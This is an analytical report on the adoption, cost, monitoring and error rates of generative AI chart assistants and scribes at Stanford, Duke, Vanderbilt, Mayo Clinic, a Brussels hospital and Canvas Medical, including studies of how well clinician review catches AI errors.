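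Two small pilots in 2024 tested fixed prompts. In one, at an ear, nose and throat clinic, the software summarised a year of notes for 29 patients before their visits, and two thirds of the summaries were usable. The other pilot produced draft shift summaries for nurses, and only one in eight was usable.

The pilot of ChatEHR's chat window began with 15 users in January 2025 and grew to 150 by June, with a waiting list. On 9 September, Stanford opened it to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, who had to watch a training video before using it. In the first three months, 1,075 people watched the video.

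Shah and colleagues overstate routine use of ChatEHR by calling all 1,075 people "routine users". Their breakdown by role lists 815 people who had used it at least once. A total of 729 had used it in two or more calendar weeks, but a person could meet that threshold by asking one question on a Friday and another the following Monday. About 100 people used it on a typical day. The reported 23,000 "sessions" seem to be individual questions, because the logs for the first 12 weeks contain 16,427 conversations and 23,633 answers.

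The Shah Lab reports that ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions as of July 2026. If the lab still counts sessions the same way, monthly use has roughly doubled since the first three months. The lab doesn't define "active", so the 3,400 could include people who tried ChatEHR only once.

### Duke let people in gradually, then all at once

By the end of 2025, about 70 people a week were using Scout, most of them staff who had worked with its developers before. Duke kept adding groups during the four-month security and governance review, including 40 people in psychiatry and 22 at the cancer centre. After that, access spread by word of mouth. Yeh and colleagues counted 867 people who used Scout in the ten months before its system-wide launch on 9 July 2026.

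Another 1,768 people used Scout for the first time in the next 29 days, or 61 new users a day compared with 2.9 before. But the earlier users had to join a research study and open Scout outside the EHR, so much of the increase probably came from removing those two requirements.

Most of the eligible staff who didn't use Scout had not taken the required course. By 6 August, 2,671 people had completed it, equal to 32% of the 8,306 eligible accounts. Of the people who completed it, 78% had used Scout, typically within two days of finishing. The logs don't show why the other two thirds of eligible staff hadn't taken the eleven-minute course. Some may not have heard of Scout, and others may have had little use for it, since the eligible group included dentists and chiropractors.

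Duke's July launch of Scout did not include registered nurses. The 148 nurses who had access through earlier routes ran an average of 36 tasks each, compared with 28 for attending physicians. These nurses were self-selected, and many had been using Scout for longer, but the launch still appears to have left out some people who would have used it often.

### How many Scout users came back

| Months after first use | People who used Scout in that month | Share |
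|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 of 753 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 359 of 661 | 54.3% |
| 3 | 271 of 571 | 47.5% |
| 6 | 157 of 342 | 45.9% |

Yeh and colleagues counted users as returning in a given calendar month if they ran at least one task that month, even after months of inactivity. Someone who first tried Scout on 30 June and used it again on 1 July counts as returning after one month. The rows also cover different sets of people, because only those who joined by January could reach six months before the study ended. The small drop between three and six months is therefore weak evidence that use levels off.

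None of these figures includes the people who joined in July, who make up most of Scout's users. The earlier users had worked with the developers or heard about Scout from a colleague, so they were probably more enthusiastic than average, which would make 45.9% too high for everyone else. But they also had to leave the EHR to use Scout, which may have lowered their retention. Of the people who started in June, 75.0% came back in July, when Scout appeared inside the EHR, compared with 54.3% of March starters who came back in April. Duke's logs should by now cover the July group's first four months, and that group's retention rate would be more useful than any published so far.

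A fifth of Scout's users ran 59% of its tasks, an average of about 90 each, compared with 16 for everyone else. Yeh and colleagues selected these 527 "power users" by the average number of tasks they ran on the days they used Scout, so the group includes 64 people who used it on only one day.

When a small group of users accounts for much of the activity, a single measure can miss a decline in use. Losing 50 of the heaviest users would sharply reduce the number of tasks but barely change the retention rate, while losing hundreds of occasional users would have the opposite effect.

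### Which figures are comparable

| | ChatEHR at Stanford | Scout at Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible at launch | About 7,000 | 8,306 |
| Completed required training | 1,075 (15%) in about three months | 2,671 (32%) in about 14 weeks, ten of them before the launch |
| Used at least once | At least 815 | 2,080 of those trained; 2,635 in all |
| Came back | 729 used it in two or more calendar weeks | 59.8% at one month, excluding the July group |
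| Regular activity | About 100 users a day | 1,299 users in the first full week after launch |

The training figures are the most comparable. Both health systems opened their tool mainly to physicians and advanced practice providers and required a short course. Duke trained twice the share in a similar time, with 835 people trained in the ten weeks before the launch and 1,836 in the 29 days after it. This doesn't show that Scout is better, because Duke launched ten months later, when models had improved and more clinicians had used a chatbot. Duke also already had hundreds of users who could recommend Scout.

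The last two rows can't support a ranking. A hundred users a day could mean the same hundred people every day or 500 people who each log in once a week. Stanford's 729 combines people who joined in September with people who joined in late November and had little time to return, so it isn't a retention rate.

### What each question costs

Stanford pays its model suppliers an average of $0.16 per question. At Duke, according to Yeh and colleagues, the median task cost fell from $1.35 in February 2026 to $0.27 by the first week of August. Budgets depend on the average, however, and a few expensive tasks raised Duke's average for that week to $1.12, seven times Stanford's.

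Duke's users also asked far more questions. In the four weeks starting with launch week, Duke's typical model bill for Scout was about $10,400 a week, or $45,000 a month, compared with $1,500 at Stanford.

Longer records explain little of the gap in cost per question. Vendors charge by the token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes. Duke's Scout used about 1.2 million tokens per task, and Stanford's ChatEHR used about 0.8 million per question. But Duke was paying about $1.14 per million tokens in June, while Stanford's figures imply roughly $0.20. Stanford may have used cheaper models, and Scout may need a more capable model because it searches in several steps.

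Duke cut its costs partly by removing an option that let users search a patient's whole history with one click. Tasks using that option had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a search of the last 30 days. Between May and July, Duke replaced it with a two-year window. Users can still search further back by entering the dates themselves, but someone who keeps the two-year window could miss a cancer treated five years ago.

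By September Duke's average had fallen to $0.25 and its median to $0.09. At these prices, model fees are unlikely to determine whether a large health system can afford a chart assistant. The staff who build and support it cost much more. Neither team has published its staff costs, though Shah and colleagues thank hundreds of people across Stanford Health Care for their part in ChatEHR.

### Is ChatEHR worth $2.2 million a year?

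Shah and colleagues estimate the value of the chat window from the time it might save. They assume that 100 people a day each ask three questions, that each answer saves ten minutes of searching, and that an hour of a physician's time is worth $120:

100 × 3 × 10 minutes = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours a day

50 hours × $120 × 365 days = $2.19 million a year

The number of questions comes from the logs, but the ten minutes is an assumption. The result changes in proportion to it:

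| Minutes saved per question | 365 days a year | 250 days a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.19 million | $1.50 million |
| 5 | $1.10 million | $750,000 |
| 3.6 | $790,000 | $540,000 |
| 1 | $220,000 | $150,000 |

Most clinicians don't work every day, but the logs record an average of 281 answers a day over the first 12 weeks, weekends included, so multiplying 300 questions a day by 365 comes close to actual use. The 250-day column would be right only if the 300 applied to working days and almost nobody used ChatEHR at weekends.

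The estimated saving of ten minutes is harder to defend. In the randomised trial of Scout by Gao and colleagues, the tool cut the typical time per case by 3.6 minutes, for cases that took almost ten minutes by hand. Many ChatEHR questions are smaller, such as whether a patient has had chemotherapy recently, which a doctor might have answered in a minute without it. Summarising a long cancer history could save far more than ten minutes, so the average might still be high, but nobody has measured it.

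Users' estimates are closer to Stanford's assumption, but the trial's timings are more reliable. In a May 2026 survey of 100 Scout users, respondents reported saving 5 to 15 minutes per patient on chart review.

The hourly rate is probably also too high, because nearly half of the 815 users in Stanford's breakdown were residents, fellows or advanced practice providers, who generally earn less than a fully trained physician.

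Even so, ChatEHR easily covers its model bill. If users' time is worth $120 an hour, it needs to save only about five seconds per question. Staff costs could reverse that conclusion. If a hypothetical team of ten worked full-time on the chat window at $200,000 each, every question would have to save about nine minutes to cover their pay.

### The larger gains come from freed beds

One of Stanford's automations finds patients who could move to Sequoia, a site for people who need less intensive care. Case managers no longer have to review about 120 charts a day, which took roughly four hours. Shah and colleagues value the saved labour at about $100,000 a year, but estimate that the 1,700 transfers a year bring in $2.4 million to $3.3 million in revenue.

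That is about $1,400 to $1,900 per transfer. Each move to Sequoia opens a bed in the main hospital, and the money comes from the sicker patient Stanford can then admit, who might otherwise have waited or gone elsewhere. A hospital with empty beds would gain almost nothing from the same software. The estimate also depends on how many transfers would have happened anyway. If case managers would have found half of these patients by hand, the automation accounts for only half the revenue.

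The hospice screen saves far more work, about 6,570 hours a year or three full-time jobs, but Shah and colleagues struggled to put a value on its wider effects. Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit, so identifying a patient doesn't reliably free a bed. A health system that chose automations by projected revenue could easily reject the screen, even though it helps staff find dying patients who may want a different kind of care.

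Stanford reported $6 million in "savings" in the first year. If that figure includes both the chat window and the Sequoia transfers, these estimates imply that the two account for $4.6 million to $5.5 million of it. Neither is a reduction in spending, because the chat window's share is clinicians' time valued on an assumption and the transfers' share is extra revenue from patients whose care also costs money.

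Some of the other automations have more modest results that are easier to interpret and that a manager could check. The Shah Lab reports that one cut the referral backlog at Stanford's contact centre from five days to two, and that another saves at least 1.7 staff hours a day on orthopaedic referrals. Extra staff or a quiet month could also have shrunk the backlog.

### Vanderbilt: a scribe for everyone on one day

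Vanderbilt gave its scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on 15 January 2025, after an eight-month pilot with about 90. By 31 March, 1,223 had used it, 1,032 of them in the previous 30 days. The scribe contributed to only 20.1% of visit notes in the last week of March, up from 4.2% just before the launch.

The active users, 84% of the total, include people who had only just tried the scribe, while the 20.1% is a share of notes that include those by clinicians who never tried it. Merlino and colleagues point out that the benefits of scribes depend on the share of visits in which clinicians use them, so the 20.1% is the better guide to the total effect.

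Wright and colleagues defend buying licences for everyone. This lowers the percentage who use the scribe but reaches people whom a selective launch would miss, such as doctors who see patients one day a week. It also produced little extra work for IT, as staff submitted 34 help desk tickets and 15 online training sessions drew 25 people in total. Low demand for help isn't always a good sign, though, because a clinician who finds the drafts too wordy may stop using them instead of asking for help.

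Vanderbilt recovered about 40% of the cost by cancelling contracts for remote human scribes and relying less on in-person scribes. This saving is more convincing than most in this field because it came from bills the hospital no longer had to pay, but a health system that never used scribes can't repeat it.

The Vanderbilt survey results are less reliable. Only 22% of the users who received the survey answered it, and those who liked the scribe were probably more likely to reply. Respondents thought they saved six minutes per visit, which would be 90 minutes over a 15-visit day, but clinicians with a scribe in the five-centre comparison study saved 16 minutes on notes per eight scheduled hours.

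### Mayo Clinic: summaries by email

*The Daily Dose* (Holmes, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at three Mayo Clinic campuses that, unlike most chart assistants, runs without being prompted. At 5 a.m. it reads each radiation oncologist's schedule, summarises the record of every patient due that day, and sends the results in one email. For new patients, it also searches for clinical trials they might be able to join.

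The email arrives without being requested, so the useful measure is how many people read it. After a month, 55 of 110 people answered a survey, and 29 said they used the summaries daily. That is 53% of respondents, or 26% of everyone surveyed if none of the others used them daily. Some users complained that summaries were wrong or left out critical information, and that the suggested trials often didn't fit the patient.

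Holmes and colleagues estimate that respondents saved a combined 560 minutes a day, using the midpoint of each answer range, although twelve respondents saved no time. The answer "more than 20 minutes" has no midpoint, and the total is correct only if the seven people who chose it saved an average of about 46 minutes each. If they saved 20 minutes each, the total falls to 380 minutes, or about seven per respondent.

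### Brussels: from 28 users to 1,028

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels is a useful foreign comparison because it uses Epic but runs its chart assistant's language model on its own server. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a one-month pilot in which 18 of 28 senior physicians used the assistant daily and five stopped after trying it. The hospital then opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people used it between May and October 2025.

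Griot and colleagues classify 561 of these users (55%) as active because they used the assistant at least once a week after their first conversation. Someone who first tried it in the final week could qualify with a single conversation, so the figure doesn't show that 55% kept using it for five months. Griot and colleagues don't report how many people had access, so the adoption rate is unknown.

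The total volume suggests light use. The 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations in 159 days, or about 94 a day across the hospital. The reported median of one conversation per active user per day must cover only the days on which a given user used the assistant, because 561 people having one conversation every day would have produced almost 90,000.

Running the model in-house keeps patient data inside the hospital but requires a server, which cost $400,000. Charging all of that to the assistant over five years, at the same level of use, would come to about $2.30 per conversation before electricity and staff. The hospital also uses the server for research and automated coding. Griot and colleagues estimate that a hospital could run a smaller model on equipment costing less than $50,000.

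### Builders rarely publish their failures

Nearly all these accounts come from people who built the tool or led its launch. At Duke, the institute that developed Scout also funded and wrote the study of its use. These writers have a reason to choose flattering definitions, such as Stanford's "routine users". Their involvement doesn't make the logs false, and the builders are often the only people with access to them.

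Shah and colleagues, who developed ChatEHR, reported that answers for the largest records took up to 50 seconds, most of it spent assembling the record. In their account for Stanford HAI, however, they wrote that the system responds in under a second even when a patient has a long history.

Trade press interviews are harder to check. Parkview's medical informatics chief told Becker's Hospital Review that a third of its providers are high users of its AI tools, a third use them occasionally, and a third are largely disengaged, but he didn't define these groups. The article also reports that Parkview reached 3 million tokens a month in January 2026. At Duke's rate of use, 3 million tokens would cover fewer than three Scout tasks, so the figure is probably not a token count.

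Missing reports are a bigger problem than reports that overstate success. In a hypothetical example, 20 health systems build chart assistants and five of the tools last. Four of the five successful teams publish, but only one of the other 15 does. A reader would find five reports and conclude that 80% of such projects succeed, when the true figure is 25%. Nobody can calculate the real figures because nobody has a list of all the projects.

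Only one in eight of Stanford's shift summaries for nurses was usable. This failure appears as an early lesson in a paper about a tool that later succeeded. A hospital whose only project had gone that badly would have had much less reason to write about it.

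## Monitoring data: what health systems can see after launch

Monitoring after launch is supposed to show whether a generative tool's answers are right and whether anyone acts on them. A usage log records only that someone asked a question. Stanford has published one of the fullest accounts of how to monitor these tools, but its data still have large gaps.

### Three levels of monitoring

Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the framework that Stanford uses. It has three levels:

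| Level | What Stanford checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Whether the tool runs, how fast, and with how many errors | More than 7,500 automation jobs, with few errors |
| Performance | Whether the output is right | Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice screen's flags |
| Impact | Whether anything useful follows | Clinicians referred 20% of the patients they had confirmed to inpatient hospice care |

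For each metric, a monitoring plan specifies when staff will review it, who must act if it changes, and what they should do.

A tool can pass the first level and fail the second. If a change to the EHR stopped nursing notes from reaching the hospice screen, the screen might keep producing flags on time from incomplete records, with no error message. To catch such failures, Stanford periodically re-extracts the records of some test patients and compares them with the original versions, as Shah and colleagues describe.

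The hospice figures show a similar gap between performance and impact. Of every 100 flagged patients whom clinicians assess, they agree with the tool on 81 but refer only about 16 (20% of 81). This isn't necessarily the software's fault, because clinicians could agree that a patient might become suitable later, and some patients may have preferred hospice care at home. The 16 referrals also don't measure the tool's effect, because clinicians would have referred some of those patients without it.

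Some tools lack data for a whole level. Stanford has no performance figure for its Sequoia transfer automation because it went live before Stanford began consistently collecting clinicians' verdicts.

### When clinicians and the tool disagree

Stanford mostly measures performance by whether clinicians agree with the output. Keyes (2025) said in a talk that if disagreement with a tool rises over time, his team looks for a cause, such as a change in how doctors write notes. But the clinicians may be wrong.

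*Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a tool that reviews the next day's operations and picks out patients with complex medical problems whom a hospitalist, a doctor specialising in hospital care, should help care for. Before launch, three reviewers agreed on the right answer for 232 past cases. The chosen model found 91% of the eligible patients, while doctors had found 55% in their ordinary work.

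After launch, the tool's specificity (the share of unsuitable patients it correctly left unflagged) appeared to fall from at least 95% to 74%. The prompt had not changed, but Wang and colleagues were now comparing the tool's results with the judgments of busy doctors instead of the reviewers' agreed answers.

Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 patients are eligible and doctors recognise 22 of them, or 55%. A perfect tool would flag all 40, but 18 of those flags would count as false alarms in the monitoring data. The tool's specificity would appear to be 77% (60 of the 78 patients whom doctors judged ineligible) instead of 100%.

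Wang and colleagues reviewed the charts of 30 patients whom the tool had flagged but doctors had rejected as not complex enough. In 12 of these cases, the doctor had overlooked qualifying criteria or the patient clearly met them. Other flags were wrong, for example because the tool's instructions didn't exclude patients who would go straight to intensive care, where these hospitalists don't work. A rise in disagreement between doctors and the tool is therefore a good reason to read some charts before changing the prompt.

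Doctors recorded a verdict on only 17% of the 6,193 cases, although the form was built into the EHR. If they mostly responded to certain kinds of case, the results may not apply to the rest.

### Few users report problems

Chart assistants get even less feedback. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users rated any answers, which is roughly 40 people if the percentage refers to the 815 who had tried it. Two thirds of their ratings were positive. Approval ranged from 73% for summaries of a patient's history to 96% for lists of barriers to discharge. With so few raters, a few people could account for much of that difference.

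At Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels, pilot users rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%). Once the whole hospital had access, users rated fewer than 1% of answers, giving 190 ratings in five months. Griot and colleagues suggest the pilot's volunteers were unusually engaged and knew the team was watching. They also point out that busy clinicians have little reason to rate an answer that is merely good enough.

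Individual ratings can be misleading too. One Brussels doctor gave an answer a thumbs up but commented that it had failed to reproduce the details of an operation. Another reported a hallucination because the assistant said the team was considering palliative care. The team was considering it, but nobody had written it down.

Suppose a chart assistant gives 1,000 answers a week and 20 are seriously wrong. If users notice half of those and report one in 20 of the errors they notice, the hospital receives one report every two weeks. If the error rate doubled, the hospital would receive one report a week and would need about three months of reports to distinguish that increase from chance.

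Reports can still reveal a new type of failure. In Brussels, a complaint about missing information led to the discovery that the hospital had indexed pathology results incorrectly. To estimate how often failures occur, Griot and colleagues suggest checking random samples of conversations and using a second model to look for unsafe answers.

### Why generative tools are harder to monitor

An AI-generated summary, unlike a sepsis score, has no later outcome to compare it with, so someone has to keep judging the text or checking it against the patient's record for as long as the tool is in use.

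*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) recommends logging the exact model version for every run, because suppliers update hosted models on their own schedules. Without that record, a hospital that notices more errors in March can't tell whether they began with a new model or a new note template.

In Wang and colleagues' tests before launch, o3-mini found 91% of eligible surgical patients, while GPT-4o mini found 23% with the same workflow. If a hospital or vendor switched such a screen to the weaker model to save money, the list would omit most eligible patients, but the system integrity metrics would still look normal.

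Stanford reruns its truth sets after model changes, which should catch such a drop. Saint-Luc hosts its own model, so it can decide when to change it. It first tests a new model on exam questions and internal tasks, then lets selected physicians try it in real work for a fixed period. Their feedback determines whether everyone else gets it.

Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a stricter rule for hosted models, under which the organisation using the model would block any update until it passed a set of tests. They acknowledge that setting a pass mark is hard when the same prompt can produce different answers. The rule would also require the supplier to keep the old version available during testing, so a hospital that buys a ready-made AI scribe would probably need this in its contract.

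Finally, a hospital might use the same model for discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions, and a separate monitoring programme for each could quickly become unaffordable.

### Monitoring a capability across several tools

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring the capabilities that tools share, such as summarising, translating or extracting data. It argues that monitoring inherited from predictive AI is based on the assumption that a model will get worse as the hospital's patients change, which doesn't hold for language models. A sepsis model tends to decline in this way because it learned from a particular group of patients. A general language model never learned the hospital's task from a particular group, so the same decline can't be assumed, though the model may still behave differently with a new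 prompt or longer records.

In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses three summarising tools that occasionally leave out information. The problem looks minor in each tool, but when the hospital combines the data, it finds that omissions occur with inputs over a certain length. It then shortens the input for all three.

Combining counts across tools can make a problem much easier to detect. Suppose staff check 200 outputs a month from each of three tools and normally find four omissions per tool. One month they find eight in each. For a single tool, a count that high would occur by chance about one month in 20, so staff might ignore it. The combined count of 24, against an expected 12, would occur by chance only about once in 700 months.

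But combining data can hide a problem. If one tool reached eight omissions and the other two stayed at four each, the total would be 16, and a total that high would occur by chance about one month in six. A hospital therefore needs to look at each tool's results as well as the total. Kellogg and colleagues also want separate monitoring for the riskiest uses, such as a model that recommends treatment without a clinician's review.

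Stanford already does something similar for hallucinations. Keyes showed a monthly report that estimated hallucination rates across ChatEHR's uses and compared three underlying models. GPT-4o mini had a much higher rate than the other two, so the team recommended replacing it. This is better evidence for the approach than the hypothetical example, but it did not test whether pooling finds problems sooner than separate monitoring.

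Kellogg and colleagues don't report a trial of their proposal. Many of their suggested measures need human reviewers or an AI judge that people must recheck periodically, and one fix may not work for every tool. The proposal would also be difficult to apply to purchased products if vendors don't disclose which model they use. Health systems could test it by running both methods on the same tools for a year and comparing how many real faults each found, how quickly, and with how many false alarms.

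### Hyperscribe: testing every new version

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the continuous testing of Hyperscribe, an ambient scribe made by the EHR company Canvas Medical. Hyperscribe turns a recorded visit into structured chart entries, such as a diagnosis or a medication order.

The team built a test set of 823 cases, 736 of them from real visits by 168 patients. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 scoring rubrics, two per case. For each one, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, chose the best and worst of several Hyperscribe outputs, and wrote weighted criteria for a good output. The team accepted a rubric only if a language model using it scored the best output above the worst in repeated runs.

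For each version of Hyperscribe, the team then generated ten notes per case, and the language model scored them against the rubrics:

| Main change | Median score | A quarter of scores were at or below |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| Prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| Structured parameters | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Detection by section of the note | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Newer language models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
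| Cheaper models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

The first three changes did not raise the median. Almost all of the improvement came when the team switched to newer language models. The tests were still useful for the last two versions because they showed that the company could cut costs without a measurable loss of quality. Using cheaper models for simple steps saved an estimated 20% to 30%.

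A score of 95% means that the note met 95% of the rubric's criteria by weight, not that 95% of the note is correct. A typical rubric had only five criteria, so a note could meet all five and still include an invented X-ray if no criterion covered it.

The team also analysed 107 comments from clinicians using Hyperscribe with patients between September and December 2025. Error reports fell from 79% of comments to 30%, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. Some comments led directly to fixes. In one note, Hyperscribe had attributed the psychiatric problems of a patient's father to the patient. The team rewrote the prompt to distinguish between speakers and switched to better speech recognition software, and complaints about this error became rare.

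The fall to 30% is weaker evidence of improvement than the test scores. It is a share of comments, not an error rate per visit, so it could also fall if dissatisfied users stopped commenting. It also gives every complaint equal weight, even though data from one patient contaminating another's is far more serious than a confusing pause button. The team listed the contamination as an example of a complex problem, and its cause was unclear.

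The project took 919 clinician hours and cost about $25,000 in computing. At about $100 an hour, the rate implied by the study's cost per rubric, the clinicians' time would cost roughly $92,000. Most of that work doesn't have to be repeated for each version, and testing another version costs about $3,600 in computing. Canvas Medical funded and ran the study of its own product, and some of the clinicians who wrote rubrics also co-wrote the paper. An outside team could check the results by scoring a sample of the notes by hand.

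### What a smaller hospital can do

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement describes organisations that assign each model a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist, but says most health systems don't yet have the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that most institutions improvised their model monitoring. One informatics leader recalled that nobody at their institution had monitored anything about five years earlier, so the first goal was to check each model once a year.

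A 25-bed hospital can ask its vendor for results like these at every update, along with error counts and response times, and shouldn't try to build its own Hyperscribe test set. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes a similar division of work, in which the developer tracks changes in the model and the hospital checks whether the tool is safe in its own workflow.

A hospital could have a doctor compare 20 randomly chosen AI-drafted notes a month with the recordings. At ten minutes per note, this would take a little over three hours a month. If the first 20 notes contained no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. If a year's 240 notes contained none, the upper limit would fall to about 1.2%, provided the tool hadn't changed during that time. The hospital could also keep recordings of 20 difficult visits, with patients' consent, and run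 them through each new version of the tool.

The share of the draft that clinicians change is also easy to track, but it is hard to interpret because fewer edits could mean that the drafts have improved or that clinicians have stopped reading them carefully. Shah and colleagues at Stanford therefore recommend also tracking how often users open the source documents.

Hospitals can request a list of measures that UCSF developed for its AI scribes, so they don't have to invent all their own. A panel of clinicians, researchers and data specialists rated possible measures on nine-point scales. To make the list, a measure needed at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility, according to UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring*. The feasibility threshold can exclude an important measure because it is hard to collect.

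### Shared monitoring is still mostly a plan

Small hospitals would benefit most from combining their data, since each sees too few errors to recognise a pattern. No service that continuously monitors generative tools across US hospitals appears to be operating yet, but several groups are working on parts of one:

- Vanderbilt has licensed its monitoring platform, VAMOS, to an open-source collaborative. UCSF, Oregon Health & Science University and Mass General Brigham are on its list of participants. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* quotes Vanderbilt's Peter Embi as describing continuous monitoring across sites as a future capability.
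- *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a service for several sites, but has tested its feasibility only in computer simulations.
- ECRI, which already collects reports of AI errors, plans to work with the FDA on tracking how AI devices perform in hospitals. In November 2026 it was still looking for hospitals to help develop the framework, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Most scribes would fall outside a programme limited to medical devices.

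A hospital can also buy monitoring software. NewYork-Presbyterian (2026) announced in August that it had adopted a platform from the company Signal 1 to manage and monitor its AI, including clinical documentation tools. The two designed the platform together. Such software can collect the data in one place, but a small hospital would still need a clinician to judge whether the notes are right.

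## Error studies, incident reports and lawsuits: how well human review works

Nearly every generative tool in a health system comes with a rule that a clinician must check its output before anyone relies on it. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, found that this safeguard is the clearest point of agreement among the documents. One includes an instruction for clinicians to confirm that a note is "true, accurate, and complete". In experiments, clinicians often miss errors in AI output, and nobody knows how often these missed errors harm patients.

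### Doctors who sent faulty drafts

In a 2025 simulation, 20 primary care doctors each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained a significant error. One had a typo in a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

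At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty AI drafts unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Even so, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

These figures imply that for each error, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the draft but left the mistake in. It is therefore less reassuring than it seems that clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they used in the live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

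The researchers suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the doctors less vigilant. If so, a more accurate tool could make its remaining errors harder to catch. The simulation had no real patients, and a doctor who knew the child might have read more carefully. Because all 20 doctors worked from drafts, the simulation also can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without AI.

Experience only partly protects reviewers against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

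| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Reading an image differs from checking a note, so these percentages don't carry over to AI scribes. But they are good evidence that senior doctors can't safely skip training on how to review AI output.

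Review works much better in some settings. *For the Record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors may be easier to catch than a language model's fluent but false sentences, because a misheard word often makes no sense in context.

Careful checking also takes time. In simulations cited by the same review, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, longer than the average time physicians using Nabla spent on a whole note in the UCLA trial. The settings differ, but thorough checking could use up the time a scribe saves. John Mafi, the trial's senior author, said in a release quoted by 24x7 that the technology requires "active physician oversight, not passive acceptance".

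### Errors in notes before and after signing

Studies of AI scribes mostly count errors in drafts. There appears to be no published audit of AI-drafted notes that clinicians had already signed, so the number of errors that remain after review can only be estimated.

In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians at UC Davis Health used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of their own drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that the physicians found omissions in 18% of these drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physician thought an error could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes.

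The vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes, and physicians had left 14.9% of them unedited. Some of those drafts may have needed no changes. The amount of editing also varied widely among physicians. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another changed 69.3%.

If 5.3% of all 7,545 drafts contained a potentially serious error, there were about 400 such drafts. If review left one in eight of these uncorrected, roughly as in the speech-recognition evidence, about 50 would have entered patients' charts. If physicians missed 65%, as in the messaging simulation, about 260 would have. Neither rate comes from scribe notes. These estimates are also not counts of injured patients, because a pharmacist, for example, might question a wrong dose before anyone took it.

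The number of errors found in drafts depends heavily on how researchers count them. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Language models searched the 565 resulting notes for possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. In 31.3% of the notes, there was at least one error that the panel did not refute. Two scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In another consultation, two scribes recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly withdrawn it.

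The scribes had no access to patient records, though hospital versions often do. Excluding the invented identities and dates that a record would have prevented, the rate falls to 24.8%. But the strict panel also rejected real errors. In one blind check, a physician upheld 20 of the 21 accepted errors in the sample and judged all nine rejected ones genuine too.

Between 28% and 97% of a sample of these notes contained an error, depending on the standard the models applied. A hospital comparing two vendors' error rates therefore needs to know how each vendor counted errors.

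The types of error are more consistent than the rates. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), physicians also reported invented examination findings, along with wrong immunisation records and billing details.

Small errors can compound after a clinician signs a note, because people copy signed notes and other AI tools summarise them (Sorin and Klang, 2026, *AI Scribe Safety*). In the invented case of the woman with a cough, a chart assistant might later report that she takes 20 mg of lisinopril and cite the note her own doctor signed.

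### Errors that the reviewer is badly placed to catch

A doctor reviewing an AI-written note can't correct an interpreter's error they don't know about. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits containing 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. Of the ten errors in translating the patient's words, the scribes carried over eight and ten, respectively. In one such error, the interpreter left out a patient's remark about not hearing well.

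A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would miss this omission however carefully they read the draft. They would probably have left the same information out of a handwritten note, so the AI scribe isn't the original cause.

Chart summaries create a similar problem, because they are meant to spare the reader from opening the sources. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* analysed 147 sets of comments from ten physicians. Their feedback was mostly positive, and they reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. One summary described a patient's moderate aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) as "severe", which could have led a doctor who trusted it to choose the wrong treatment.

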